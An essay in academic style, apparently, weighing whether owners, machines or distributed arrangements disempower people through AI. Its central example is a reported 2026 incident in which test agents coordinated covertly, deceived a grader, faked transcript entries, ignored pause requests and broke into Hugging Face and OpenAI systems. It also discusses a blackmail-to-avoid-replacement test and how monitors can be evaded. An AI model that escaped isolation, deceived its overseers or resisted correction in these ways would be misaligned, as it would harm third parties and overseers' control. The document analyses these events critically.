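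The definition is also meant to repair a weakness in ANT. Latour insisted that anyone who mentions an agency must describe what it did and show which observable traces it left. The geographer Andrew Barry complained that this rule makes researchers sceptical of interests and feelings that nobody has recorded. The rule can also keep a problem from becoming public. Barry had environmental damage in mind, but *Thesis Eleven*'s contributors see the same difficulty with AI, where firms keep much of the evidence to themselves and many claims are about machines that do not exist.

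They get round the rule by treating present traces as evidence of future programmes of action, which by definition have left no traces yet. For example, a researcher may infer from an application to build a data centre that a larger model is planned. This extension is sensible because investors and governments already act on such expectations, and a study that left them out would miss much of what holds the AI industry together.

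*From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* offers no way to tell a good inference about goals from a bad one, so almost anything that has grown could count as seeking to grow further. James's contrast suggests a test, which is to block the path to a supposed goal and see whether the system looks for another. If OpenAI stopped training successors, today's chatbot would still flatter its users, even though the data from those conversations would no longer help train a new model. The company, however, would have to look for another way to grow. In this example it is mostly the company that seeks growth, so the chatbot case gives more support than the article suggests to the view that the owners of AI systems disempower people.

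The article also denies that current systems have motives, even when their output resembles the product of one. In 2025 Anthropic reported a simulated test in which its model Claude Opus 4 read emails suggesting that an engineer was having an affair, and then threatened to expose him to avoid being replaced. According to the article, this happened because the model had learned from human writing, which contains plenty of blackmail, and because Anthropic's staff had written a scenario that made blackmail the likely continuation. By Anthropic's account, the scenario left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement.

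This is a fair objection to that test, because a scene that gives a character only two choices is weak evidence of what the character would do with many.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The hacking exercises of July 2026 left the agents many more choices. The exercises came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves.

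OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but let them fetch software packages from a shared store. An agent stuck on an impossible task found it could leave messages there. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the store as a message board, and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden strings without doing the exercises. But they had also read the research paper behind ExploitGym and concluded that the automated grader would check how they had obtained each string, so they looked for a way to deceive it.

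One agent with a large budget took over the notes of the board's founder and sent out hundreds of assignments. The agents' search for clues about the marker led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They found working logins that users had left exposed online, and on 11 July about 700 agents took part in breaking into the company's systems. Early on 12 July a large share stopped at the same moment, for reasons that METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's staff found them after an alert on 19 July.

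The explanation that worked for the blackmail test does not apply here. Nobody wrote a scenario to make an attack on Hugging Face likely, and under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any flaw other than the specified one. The agents also ran commands on another company's servers, rather than only writing about hacking.

The agents' mistake about the marker is even better evidence. OpenAI's version of the marker never checked how an agent had obtained the string, so any agent on the board could have submitted its string days earlier and received full marks. Because the attack gained them nothing, the real scoring rule cannot explain it. An explanation has to mention how the agents misjudged the marker and what they were trying to get from it. People explain one another in the same way. A woman runs for a train that left an hour ago because she wants to catch it and thinks it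 is still there. A statistical account of how the model picks each word can also be correct, as can an account of the woman's neurons.

Habit might still explain this behaviour, since OpenAI found that training had rewarded some agents for searching for hidden files and evaluation code, which may have inclined them to look around wherever they could. But habit alone does not easily account for what happened when OpenAI repaired the software store. In early July its engineers took the store offline after an outage, removed the exposed credentials and blocked the known way of gaining control. The repair also wiped an earlier message board. By 8 July, agents in new runs had found different ways to leave messages and reach the internet. OpenAI points out that their model had been in training while the earlier board existed, so they probably carried over a disposition rather than a memory. Still,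 like Romeo and unlike the filings, they found another route when the first was blocked.

The Decoder puts "motives" in quotation marks when it reports METR's call for investigations into what drives such incidents. The quotation marks are reasonable. If a motive is a felt desire, neither METR nor OpenAI has shown one, and the *Thesis Eleven* article is right to be cautious. But if a motive is a state that explains which approach a system takes and predicts what it will do when someone blocks that approach, then these agents had one, which was to get a better test score.

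The transcripts that METR read show agents recognising that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joining because they thought it would help the others. Fortune (2026) had reported earlier, in July, that the AI did not know it was hacking and was only completing a task. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and sought access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is what Bostrom predicted, but on a small scale, because the access served a narrow purpose. METR found that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly about understanding the marker.

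These reports may not be fully reliable. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions that METR's investigators could pursue, and could remove information that was not public. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed beyond what the report notes. The investigators had six days on the premises and some 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. They could not rule out that it misled them. Collins and Yearley objected that sociologists had to learn about scallops from biologists. METR's investigators depended on a less independent source, because they learned about the agents largely through a model that was involved in the incident.

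Latour's rule about observable traces also faces a new problem, because these agents, unlike a speed bump, can fake the traces they leave. They did extensive research on how to falsify the record of their own actions, and METR found faked entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All of these were small experiments, apparently aimed at the automated marker rather than at human investigators. Barry worried about what leaves no trace, and researchers who study agents like these also have to worry about traces made to mislead.

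### What each answer explains

The machine answer explains why the attack happened and why it targeted Hugging Face. No person picked the target, recruited the participants or kept going when the first attempts failed. The answer explains the outcome less well, because Hugging Face shut the agents out, and OpenAI deactivated the main model and encrypted it. People lost control of some servers for several days, which is alarming, but it isn't disempowerment because the loss was temporary.

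It is also hard to say which machine would have held the power. The agents blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Some saw what was going on and declined to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. One agent hesitated because the attack looked unauthorised, then carried on when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Harari's image of a knife that decides for itself describes a single machine, so it doesn't account for agents that overrule each other.

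The owner's decisions explain most of what made the attack possible. OpenAI switched off safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but did not run them on these exercises, and it now says they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concentrates on the signs the company missed. OpenAI's technical report describes one from 27 June, when responders traced a security alert to agents that were using the software store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

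Ownership does not explain the attack itself. OpenAI neither wanted it nor profited from it, and the same agents later broke into OpenAI's own cluster. OpenAI did choose an objective, as the owners Kasy describes do, but the agents spent days trying to satisfy a marker that existed only in their reading of somebody else's paper.

OpenAI was able to stop the agents, as the later pause in some of its training confirms, so the view that people are disempowered by the owners of AI systems does not fail completely. But between 8 and 19 July nobody in charge at OpenAI understood that there was anything to stop, and its power to switch the agents off was of little use during that time.

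The distributed answer explains how the agents could do so much. METR thinks that together they reached results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. They needed the shared store, the impossible tasks, the published paper, the exposed logins and the flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Callon's account of the scallops also fits surprisingly well. A few agents defined the problem so that everyone needed the same solution, and others then accepted roles in solving it. Recruiters persuaded agents with little budget left to risk their own tasks in experiments for the rest. As with Latour's gunman, the participants ended up pursuing a goal that none of them had started with.

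After the incident, OpenAI made a kind of comparison that Latour never offered for the gun. It tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. But if its measurement is even roughly right, much of the danger depended on the instructions and software that OpenAI had put around the model.

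The distributed answer leaves out how the agents differ from everything else on its list. The software store, the logins and the agents all made a difference to what happened, and under the rule of symmetry a researcher describes them in the same words. But when engineers closed a route through the store, the agents looked for another one, while the store stayed as the engineers had left it. A company that wants to prevent the next break-in has to know which parts of the arrangement will look for another route. It can replace every exposed login it finds, but agents that still need one will keep looking, whereas a login that nobody is looking for may sit on a public page for years without doing harm.

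## Does the question of owners versus machines disappear?

Someone who has read about the break-in at Hugging Face might ask how much of it was OpenAI's doing and how much the agents'. On the strong form of the distributed answer, this is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its length. A comparison is not yet an argument, but a supporter could offer this one:

1. Owners, machines and rules produce disempowerment together.
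2. None of them would produce it alone.
3. When causes interact, no fact settles how large a share each one has.
4. To ask whether owners or machines disempower people is to ask for their shares, or for a single source.
5. So the question has no answer.

Latour comes close to the first two steps in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, where he writes that action belongs to "an association of actants". But the claim that no part would disempower people alone is false as it stands. A mining company that owned a town's houses and its only shop could take away most of the residents' say over their lives without any software. The argument needs only the weaker claim that no part alone would disempower people nearly as much as all the parts do together. That is plausible for AI, since a model that nobody runs does nothing, and a company without a model has to find people to carry out its wishes.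 It is still uncertain whether interacting causes really have no shares in the result, and whether people who ask about owners and machines want to know about shares at all.

### Bricks and mortar

The case against shares comes from biology. In the early 1970s, scientists were arguing about how much of a person's intelligence came from genes and upbringing respectively, and the geneticist Richard Lewontin thought many of them had misunderstood what they were measuring. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), Lewontin imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, anyone can measure their contributions by counting the bricks. If one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would be absurd. Lewontin found it even more absurd to say what proportion of a plant's height comes from fertiliser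 and what proportion from water.

The philosopher Elliott Sober addressed the problem in a 1988 article, "Apportioning Causal Responsibility", by comparing genes and environment with forces in Newton's physics. When gravity and an electric field both act on a particle, a physicist can calculate the acceleration that each would produce alone, and the two add up to the actual acceleration. Nobody can divide a plant's height between genes and environment this way, because no plant grows without both a seed and an environment.

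Hiring software lies somewhere between the plant and the particle. A scoring model can't reject anyone unless an employer uses it, but the employer could still reject people on its own, though more slowly.

Some philosophers think that one thing can be more of a cause than another. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, defends the everyday use of such comparisons. One example is two factories that pollute the same river, which is an easy case because the waste from each can be added up. Another example, which politician or policy was more of a cause of the deaths from Covid-19, is closer to the case of AI, since the effect of a lockdown depends on whether people can get tests and sick pay. Kaiserman (2016), in *Causal Contribution*, takes a position in between, that causation itself has no degrees but causes can contribute to an effect to different extents. Kaiserman proposes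 to analyse these extents with probabilities.

### Dividing a hundred units of harm

When causes interact, it is hard to measure how much each contributes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an owner without AI causes 10 units of disempowerment, an AI system without that owner also causes 10, and the two together cause 100. Removing either one reduces the harm by 90, from 100 to 10. These reductions can't be each one's share of the harm, because they add up to 180 and the total harm is only 100.

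In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a better way to divide a joint result, for games in which players gain by cooperating. Weisstein, in *Shapley Value*, defines a player's value as the average of what that player adds, taken over every order in which the players could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

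Here $N$ is the list of all $n$ parts, $S$ is any group that leaves out part $i$, and $v(S)$ is the harm that group causes. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. With one owner and one AI system, there are two orders. Whichever part joins first adds 10 and whichever joins second adds 90, so each part's average is 50, and the shares do add up to 100.

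Now suppose a second company could run the same system equally well, and the two companies together would still cause only 10 without it. The AI system adds 10 in the third of the orders where it joins first and 90 in the rest, so its average is about 63.3, and each company's is about 18.3. Removing one company would now prevent nothing, because the other would still run the system.

The shares also change when somebody counts the same things differently, without a real addition like the second company that might seem to justify the change. One researcher could count the AI system as two parts, a model and a data centre, neither of which works without the other. Another could leave the system whole and count the owner as two parts, a board and an engineering staff that need each other.

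| How someone counts the parts | Owner side | AI side |
|---|---|---|
| One owner, one AI system | 50 | 50 |
| Two interchangeable owners, one AI system | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| One owner; AI system counted as model and data centre | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| Owner counted as board and engineers; one AI system | 63.3 | 36.7 |

Game theorists treat this as a way to cheat. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) considers two people who supply data that is valuable only in combination. Under Shapley's rule, each receives half the payment. If one registers under two names, and the data under both names is needed, that person receives two thirds. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) proves that splitting can also reduce a voter's power. If two blocs must both agree, each has half the power. But if one bloc splits into two halves, and the other bloc needs only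 one of them for a majority, the two halves together have only a third.

Shapley's rule has a good defence as long as everyone agrees on the list of players. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives three conditions: the players who make a difference divide the whole result among themselves, a player's name does not affect its share, and shares from two games add up when the games are combined. Only Shapley's rule meets all three. But none of the conditions determines whether a data centre is a separate player. Latour saw this difficulty when he asked how many actants an overhead projector contains, and he concluded that the philosophy of technology has "little use for arithmetic". Deciding what to count is a particular problem for STS researchers, who like to open black boxes. A researcher who divided the machine into its parts but treated the company as a single player could give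 the machine more credit just because she had counted more of its parts.

These points count against assigning exact shares to the owner and the system, but they don't rule out every comparison. My numbers would make ranking the two look hopeless only because they treat both alike.

Suppose instead that the owner alone causes 60, the AI system alone causes nothing, and together they cause 100. Shapley's rule gives the owner 80 and the system 20. Counting the system as two indispensable parts, a model and a data centre, lowers the owner's share to 73.3, but the owner keeps more than 60 however many such parts a researcher counts. So a researcher can sometimes say that one side matters much more than the other without giving a precise figure.

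### What people want to know when they ask

The argument is weakest where it assumes that people are asking for shares or a single source. Lewontin distinguished dividing up causes that interact from finding out which of two alternative causes was at work. For example, a doctor may ask whether a child's disorder comes from one rare gene or from many ordinary genes interacting with the child's surroundings. That question has an answer, at least in principle, and Lewontin thought it worth finding, partly because the treatment may differ.

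"Was it the owner or the machine?" is sometimes a question like the doctor's. When a company's agents break into another firm's servers, investigators need to know whether somebody told them to. Nobody at OpenAI had told its agents to do so in July. If an executive had ordered the attack, isolating the agents better would have been a poor remedy, because the executive could have ordered the engineers to remove the isolation. Investigators don't need to calculate what percentage of the attack was due to the owner or the machine to establish whether anyone ordered it.

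People who worry about AI and power also ask who decides. In the Workday case, if Chang is right, the employer can override any single rejection but cannot inspect the software's rules, and the applicant can do neither. The applicant still lacks the ability to override even if, as Callon and Law might add, the employer's ability to do so is an effect of the office, the contract and the software.

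Who gains is an easier question still, because money can be added up. Nobody can say what fraction of a model's usefulness came from the Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI, but their wages and the size of Microsoft's stake are both known. Kasy's account of AI therefore holds up fairly well against the argument. Autor reads Kasy as asking whose values AI will pursue, which can be answered without working out each contributor's share. Harari's fear also holds up if he means that people are handing over decisions they will be unable to take back. Whether they can take them back depends on who could stop the system, which can also be determined in particular cases.

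The argument does refute the slogan that the danger comes from billionaires and has nothing to do with the machines. It also refutes the opposite slogan, since both name only one source of a danger that has several.

### Whether "assemblage" is only a new name

STS researchers often call a working arrangement of unlike parts an assemblage. A sceptic may suspect that the word means "owners plus machines" and adds nothing. In *What has become of critique?*, Mills makes a similar complaint about ANT as a whole. He grants that its vocabulary is new but sees nothing new in its basic point, that people construct society. He cites two historians of economics, Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah, who called the claim that order is made rather than found "unprepossessing".

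The sceptic is right about sentences like "The assemblage disempowers job applicants". If we replace "the assemblage" with its parts, we get "Employers, Workday and its software disempower job applicants", which loses no meaning. The plainer sentence is better because applicants can see from it whom to write to.

The best reply is that a list of parts leaves out what happens when they combine. In the invented example, 80 of the 100 units appear only when the parts combine. Latour made a bolder claim of this kind about the gunman's new goal. A combination can also change while the parts on the list stay the same. For example, OpenAI found that a model attacked infrastructure far less often inside the ordinary ChatGPT product, yet "OpenAI plus its model" describes both situations equally well.

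Callon had another reason for preferring the French word *agencement*, often translated as "assemblage": Mills quotes him as including in it the statements people make about the arrangement, much as operating instructions are part of a device. A company's written rule about when it will stop training a model may affect what both the owners and the machine do, though it is neither.

These replies justify describing how the parts connect, which can be done in plain English. Using the word "assemblage" adds nothing to a list of owners and machines unless the writer also describes those connections.

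### A table instead of shares

Lewontin wanted geneticists to study which outcome goes with each combination of genes and environment, instead of studying shares. Biologists call a table of these outcomes a norm of reaction. In his example, two other researchers had raised fruit fly larvae at three temperatures. A few genetic types survived poorly at every temperature, but most did well at some and poorly at others. A type that survived better than another in the cold could survive worse in the heat.

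A similar table for AI would have owners along one side and systems along the other. If a system disempowered people under every owner, like the larvae that did badly at every temperature, the machine answer would be right about that system. The owner answer would be right about any owner who disempowered people with every system. The distributed answer would be right where the result depended on the combination of owner and system.

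Such a table would also be more useful than shares for deciding what to do. Lewontin pointed out that genes can account for all of a trait's variation in a population, yet the trait can still change completely when the environment changes. Likewise, even if owners caused 95 percent of the disempowerment from AI, changing the machines could still be worthwhile.

Nobody has filled in this table, but three tests can help fill in parts of it: replacing the owner, replacing the system, and asking who can withdraw from the arrangement and what they would lose by withdrawing. The events of 2026 provide some evidence for each test.

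### Replacing the owner

In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on whether to pause some of their training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores.) Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its own safety rules. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to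 the public.

This suggests that it matters which company owns a system. But the companies' earlier promises gave reason to expect Anthropic to be the more willing of the two to pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if its models' abilities exceeded its ability to control them. It rolled back this commitment in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

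Anthropic's condition refers to other companies, so its promise now depends on its position among them as well as its own values. Such a position can affect an owner's reasoning. In the invented case of two interchangeable companies, either could truthfully say that stopping alone would not reduce the harm, yet if both stopped, it would fall from 100 to 10. Real AI companies are not interchangeable, and a pause by one of the leaders might well slow the others or give regulators time. Anthropic could also have kept its promise and accepted the loss of business. Its change of policy shows that competition can influence an owner, but it does not show that the owner had no choice.

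The comparison in August is poor evidence because the companies had different models and different problems, and because a statement about what a report requires is not the same as a decision made during an emergency.

It also compares two similar owners. Kasy's argument is about everyone who controls the means of prediction, and replacing one investor-backed company with another leaves that group in control. Testing his view would require a different kind of owner, such as a public body accountable to the people its systems affected.

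Studying more companies would not necessarily solve this. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) describes a common view among biologists that, although no one can divide a single plant's height among its causes, one factor may still account for more of the differences within a population. Lewontin warned that genes can appear unimportant in such comparisons simply because the population's members are genetically alike. Similarly, if nearly all frontier AI companies depend on private investors, the type of ownership will explain very little of the difference between them, even if changing it would have a large effect.

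### Replacing the system

OpenAI also ran something close to a test in which the owner stayed the same and the system changed. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an experiment based on the hardest tasks from the July hacking exercises. Researchers planted tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never tried.

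The result counts against the view that a system merely carries out its owner's wishes, because one owner got very different behaviour from two systems under similar instructions. But it doesn't clearly favour the machine answer either. Astra behaved differently at least partly because OpenAI had trained it to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorised scope, so the owner affected what happened by changing the system.

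There is also reason for some caution about a company's own test, published shortly before it releases the product. Later in September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, so one model's good behaviour in a simulation did not guarantee that the company's other models would behave well.

Replacing the system would do much less for a job applicant. If an employer swapped Workday's software for a rival's, with equally secret rules and no better way to appeal, different people might get interviews, but applicants in general would have no more influence than before. Replacing the software with a published list of criteria might give them some influence, because they could then point to a mistake. Their influence in this case depends on whether they can see and contest the rules, so a very simple scoring program could leave them with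 as little as an advanced AI model would.

### Who can withdraw, and at what cost

The pauses are better evidence of who can withdraw. OpenAI stopped part of its training in the summer, and no AI system prevented it. The company restarted its large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. After the research model reached the internet that month, OpenAI stopped again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October.

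This is a serious difficulty for the view that AI systems already hold power over the companies that build them. But OpenAI withdrew from only part of the arrangement. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products and other research continued during the summer pause. Withdrawing the products would have been a much harder test, because customers had built their work around them and OpenAI needed the income.

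OpenAI acknowledged that the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models does. These are large burdens, but the company could evidently bear them while competing with Anthropic and others. However, two weeks and eleven days are too short to show much about whether a company could stop for a year.

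Some of the spending should make the next withdrawal easier. Under the new rules, when the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

Stopping a system still depends on noticing that something is wrong. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

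The company's plans could make withdrawal harder in a different way. OpenAI expects AI models soon to do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Its staff would then rely on the output of some models to decide when to stop others. They would still have the authority to switch everything off, but doing so would also remove the defences, so they might hesitate just when they needed to act. If so, the owner would have lost power without any machine seizing it, and the August pause would be a poor guide to what the company could do later.

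Other people had far fewer options during the pauses. A business that used OpenAI's models could switch to another supplier, at some expense. A job applicant can avoid screening software only by giving up the jobs that require it. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. An organisation that had never agreed to deal with those agents had no contract to cancel and had to rely on OpenAI to stop them.

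## Who is responsible when many parts act together

The organisations that OpenAI's agents broke into may want an explanation, an apology or money, as well as an end to the break-ins. Any of these wishes can lead someone to ask who is responsible, but the word has several meanings. Suppose a dog gets out through an open gate and bites a postman. The dog caused the injury, and so did whoever left the gate open. The dog's owner is answerable for it, because the postman can fairly ask her what happened and what she is going to do about it. She is blameworthy only if she did something wrong, such as leaving the gate open herself. If a visitor left it open while she was at work, she may not be to blame, but in many places she is still liable, meaning she has to pay.

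Blame has the strictest conditions. De Vaujany, Leclercq-Vandelannoitte and colleagues describe two common ones in *Rethinking Responsibility in the Digital Age*. The control condition requires that a person acted freely and on purpose, and the knowledge condition requires that she understood well enough what she was doing. The researchers think this view no longer suits digital technology. In one of their examples, someone posts a harmless remark on X, and much later an algorithm groups it with other posts in a way that makes its author look racist. But the two conditions handle this example well. The author could neither foresee nor control what happened to her remark, so she is not to blame for it.

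### Many hands and learning machines

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, so it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this idea to computers in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The programmers had made errors, the manufacturer had left out the physical safety locks of an earlier model and was slow to believe reports of injuries, and hospital staff had got used to error messages they did not understand. Nissenbaum also complained that software companies insisted on owning their programs but denied liability for what the programs did.

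Several people could have done better in the Therac case, but in 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias drew attention to cases in which perhaps nobody could. He imagined a system that learns from experience how to move lifts, and one day leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour. Matthias reasoned that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it will do. Neither the makers nor the users of a learning machine can predict what it will do once it has learned from its surroundings. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, because it would be unfair to blame any of these people and pointless to blame the machine.

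Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that there are four separate problems. There may be nobody to blame for a harm. The people involved may be unable to explain it to the victim, and officials may be unable to explain it to the public. Engineers may also fail to see that they have a duty to prevent it. An airline or a ministry could fix some of these problems without fixing the others, for example by keeping records that let it explain an accident for which nobody deserves blame.

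Some philosophers deny that there are any responsibility gaps. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) argues that a harm is either nobody's fault or indirectly the fault of the designers, manufacturers or regulators who let the machine be too risky. This fits the break-in at Hugging Face better than Matthias's argument does. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that the agents would choose that company, but people there chose to run the hacking exercises without the usual safeguards and monitors. They can be to blame for taking that risk, just as a man who fires a rifle into a wood where people are walking can be to blame without knowing whom he will hit. Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse with each incident, since no AI company can now claim never to have heard of agents leaving a test environment.

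Peter Königs (2022) raises a different doubt, arguing that people who worry about responsibility gaps have not said clearly when the gaps occur or why they would be so bad. Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, as a calamity is. But the meaning of a word cannot show that what it describes has bad consequences. A better reply would point to a harm, such as companies having less reason to prevent accidents if nobody has to pay for them. A legislature can deal with that, however, by making companies liable even when they are not to blame, as a dog's owner can be.

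*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2025) proposes splitting the concept into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. The division is useful because the remedies differ. Better records would help when investigators cannot find out who was responsible, but they would only document the problem when the people who ought to control a system do not control it.

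Even when someone is liable, people who have suffered a serious harm often also want someone to blame, and if they find no suitable person, they may blame an unsuitable one.

### The nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when something goes wrong in an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, although in a car that part protects the driver.

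Her main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open, and water drained out. The backup supply failed because somebody had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. Amid many alarms, the operators concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

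Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission wrote that without human failures it would have been a minor incident. Elish does not deny that the operators made it worse, but they had to infer the water level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had decided not to shut down the reactor to repair it. The commission found problems of this kind too, but according to Elish the press and later documentaries kept telling the story of blundering operators.

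Elish finds a similar pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. The plane's speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who were used to computers doing most of the flying, put the plane into a stall and did not recover. An Airbus pilot gives instructions to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. Pilots therefore get little practice flying without its help, but they may suddenly need that skill when something goes wrong.

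Elish opens with a third accident, in which a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona in March 2018. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel to take over in an emergency. After Elish wrote, the case went much as one would expect from her concept. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and charged Vasquez the next year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal investigators had found that Vasquez was looking at her phone, and that Uber had supervised its drivers badly and done too little about the boredom of watching a car drive itself.

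Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who were trying to do their job with misleading instruments, the driver could have watched the road. It seems right to give her some of the blame, but the company faced no comparable consequence. Elish's concept covers both the person who could hardly have done better and the person who takes all the blame for a fault that several people share. Better instruments would help the first person, while the second needs a prosecutor who also looks at the company.

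Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local branches of the British Post Office, after accounting software made by Fujitsu showed money missing from their branches. The software was faulty. The accused had not caused the losses it showed, and in many branches no money was missing. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and the accused had no access to the records that would have provided that evidence.

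### Whether the distributed answer lets owners escape

The people who convicted the sub-postmasters wrongly trusted a machine over the humans who worked with it. Critics of distributed agency fear a different mistake, in which powerful owners escape blame by attributing harm to an arrangement of firms, machines and rules. Latour's remark that the gunman and the gun must share responsibility seems to invite this. The sociologist Monica Casper warned in 1994 that attributing agency to nonhumans can deflect attention from the people who hold power.

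Timaite and Castelle update this warning in *Agents without Agency*, which they presented at a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, when AI companies were promising that agents would soon join the workforce. Drawing on linguistic anthropology, they argue that something's agency depends on how others treat it, above all on whether people hold it accountable. They deny that agency is something a model has, or can have more of.

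Timaite and Castelle use a scheme by the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman that divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve an end, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means being praised or blamed by others, and having a right or a duty to act. Timaite and Castelle applied the scheme to six definitions of an agent that computer scientists published in the 1990s. All six included control and design, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any part of accountability. Timaite and Castelle argue that researchers who now describe models as increasingly "agentic" also leave out accountability, and that companies benefit because blame for a failure can move from the developer to the model. They use the term "agency washing" for what might follow if models became legal persons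 and companies could avoid liability for them.

Timaite and Castelle suggest testing whether an AI system is an agent by asking its users if they would blame it for a failure, expect it to answer truthfully for what it did, or exchange gifts with it. They think these questions sound absurd for now. They also compare researchers who look for deception in models to diviners among the Azande of central Africa, because both assume a hidden agent and then discover one.

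The break-in at Hugging Face is hard to explain on this view. For days nobody at OpenAI was treating the agents as anything in particular, yet the agents planned an attack and divided the work. In Enfield and Kockelman's terms, they had plenty of flexibility and almost no accountability. Reporting those two findings separately would be clearer than asking whether the agents had agency.

The idea of agency washing has a deeper problem. If people make something an agent by treating it as one, a company that persuaded everybody to blame its model would have turned the model into an agent. To say that the company deceived people, Timaite and Castelle need a standard by which public opinion can be wrong about what is an agent. They mention legal enforcement, but a legislature can be wrong about that too.

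In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that an organisation should give responsibility only to those whom penalties can reliably influence. They object that if moral status depended on social perception, a product could acquire it through enough advertising. Officials care about their rank, income and freedom, and cannot choose to stop caring, whereas an engineer can copy a digital system, delete it, or change what it tries to avoid. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that only humans should be responsible moral agents in a bureaucracy.

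A company, like an AI system, cannot go to prison, but courts can fine it. The fine reaches the shareholders, and often the managers, who can then change what the company does. A fine on an AI system would really be a fine on its owner, because the money would have to come from the owner.

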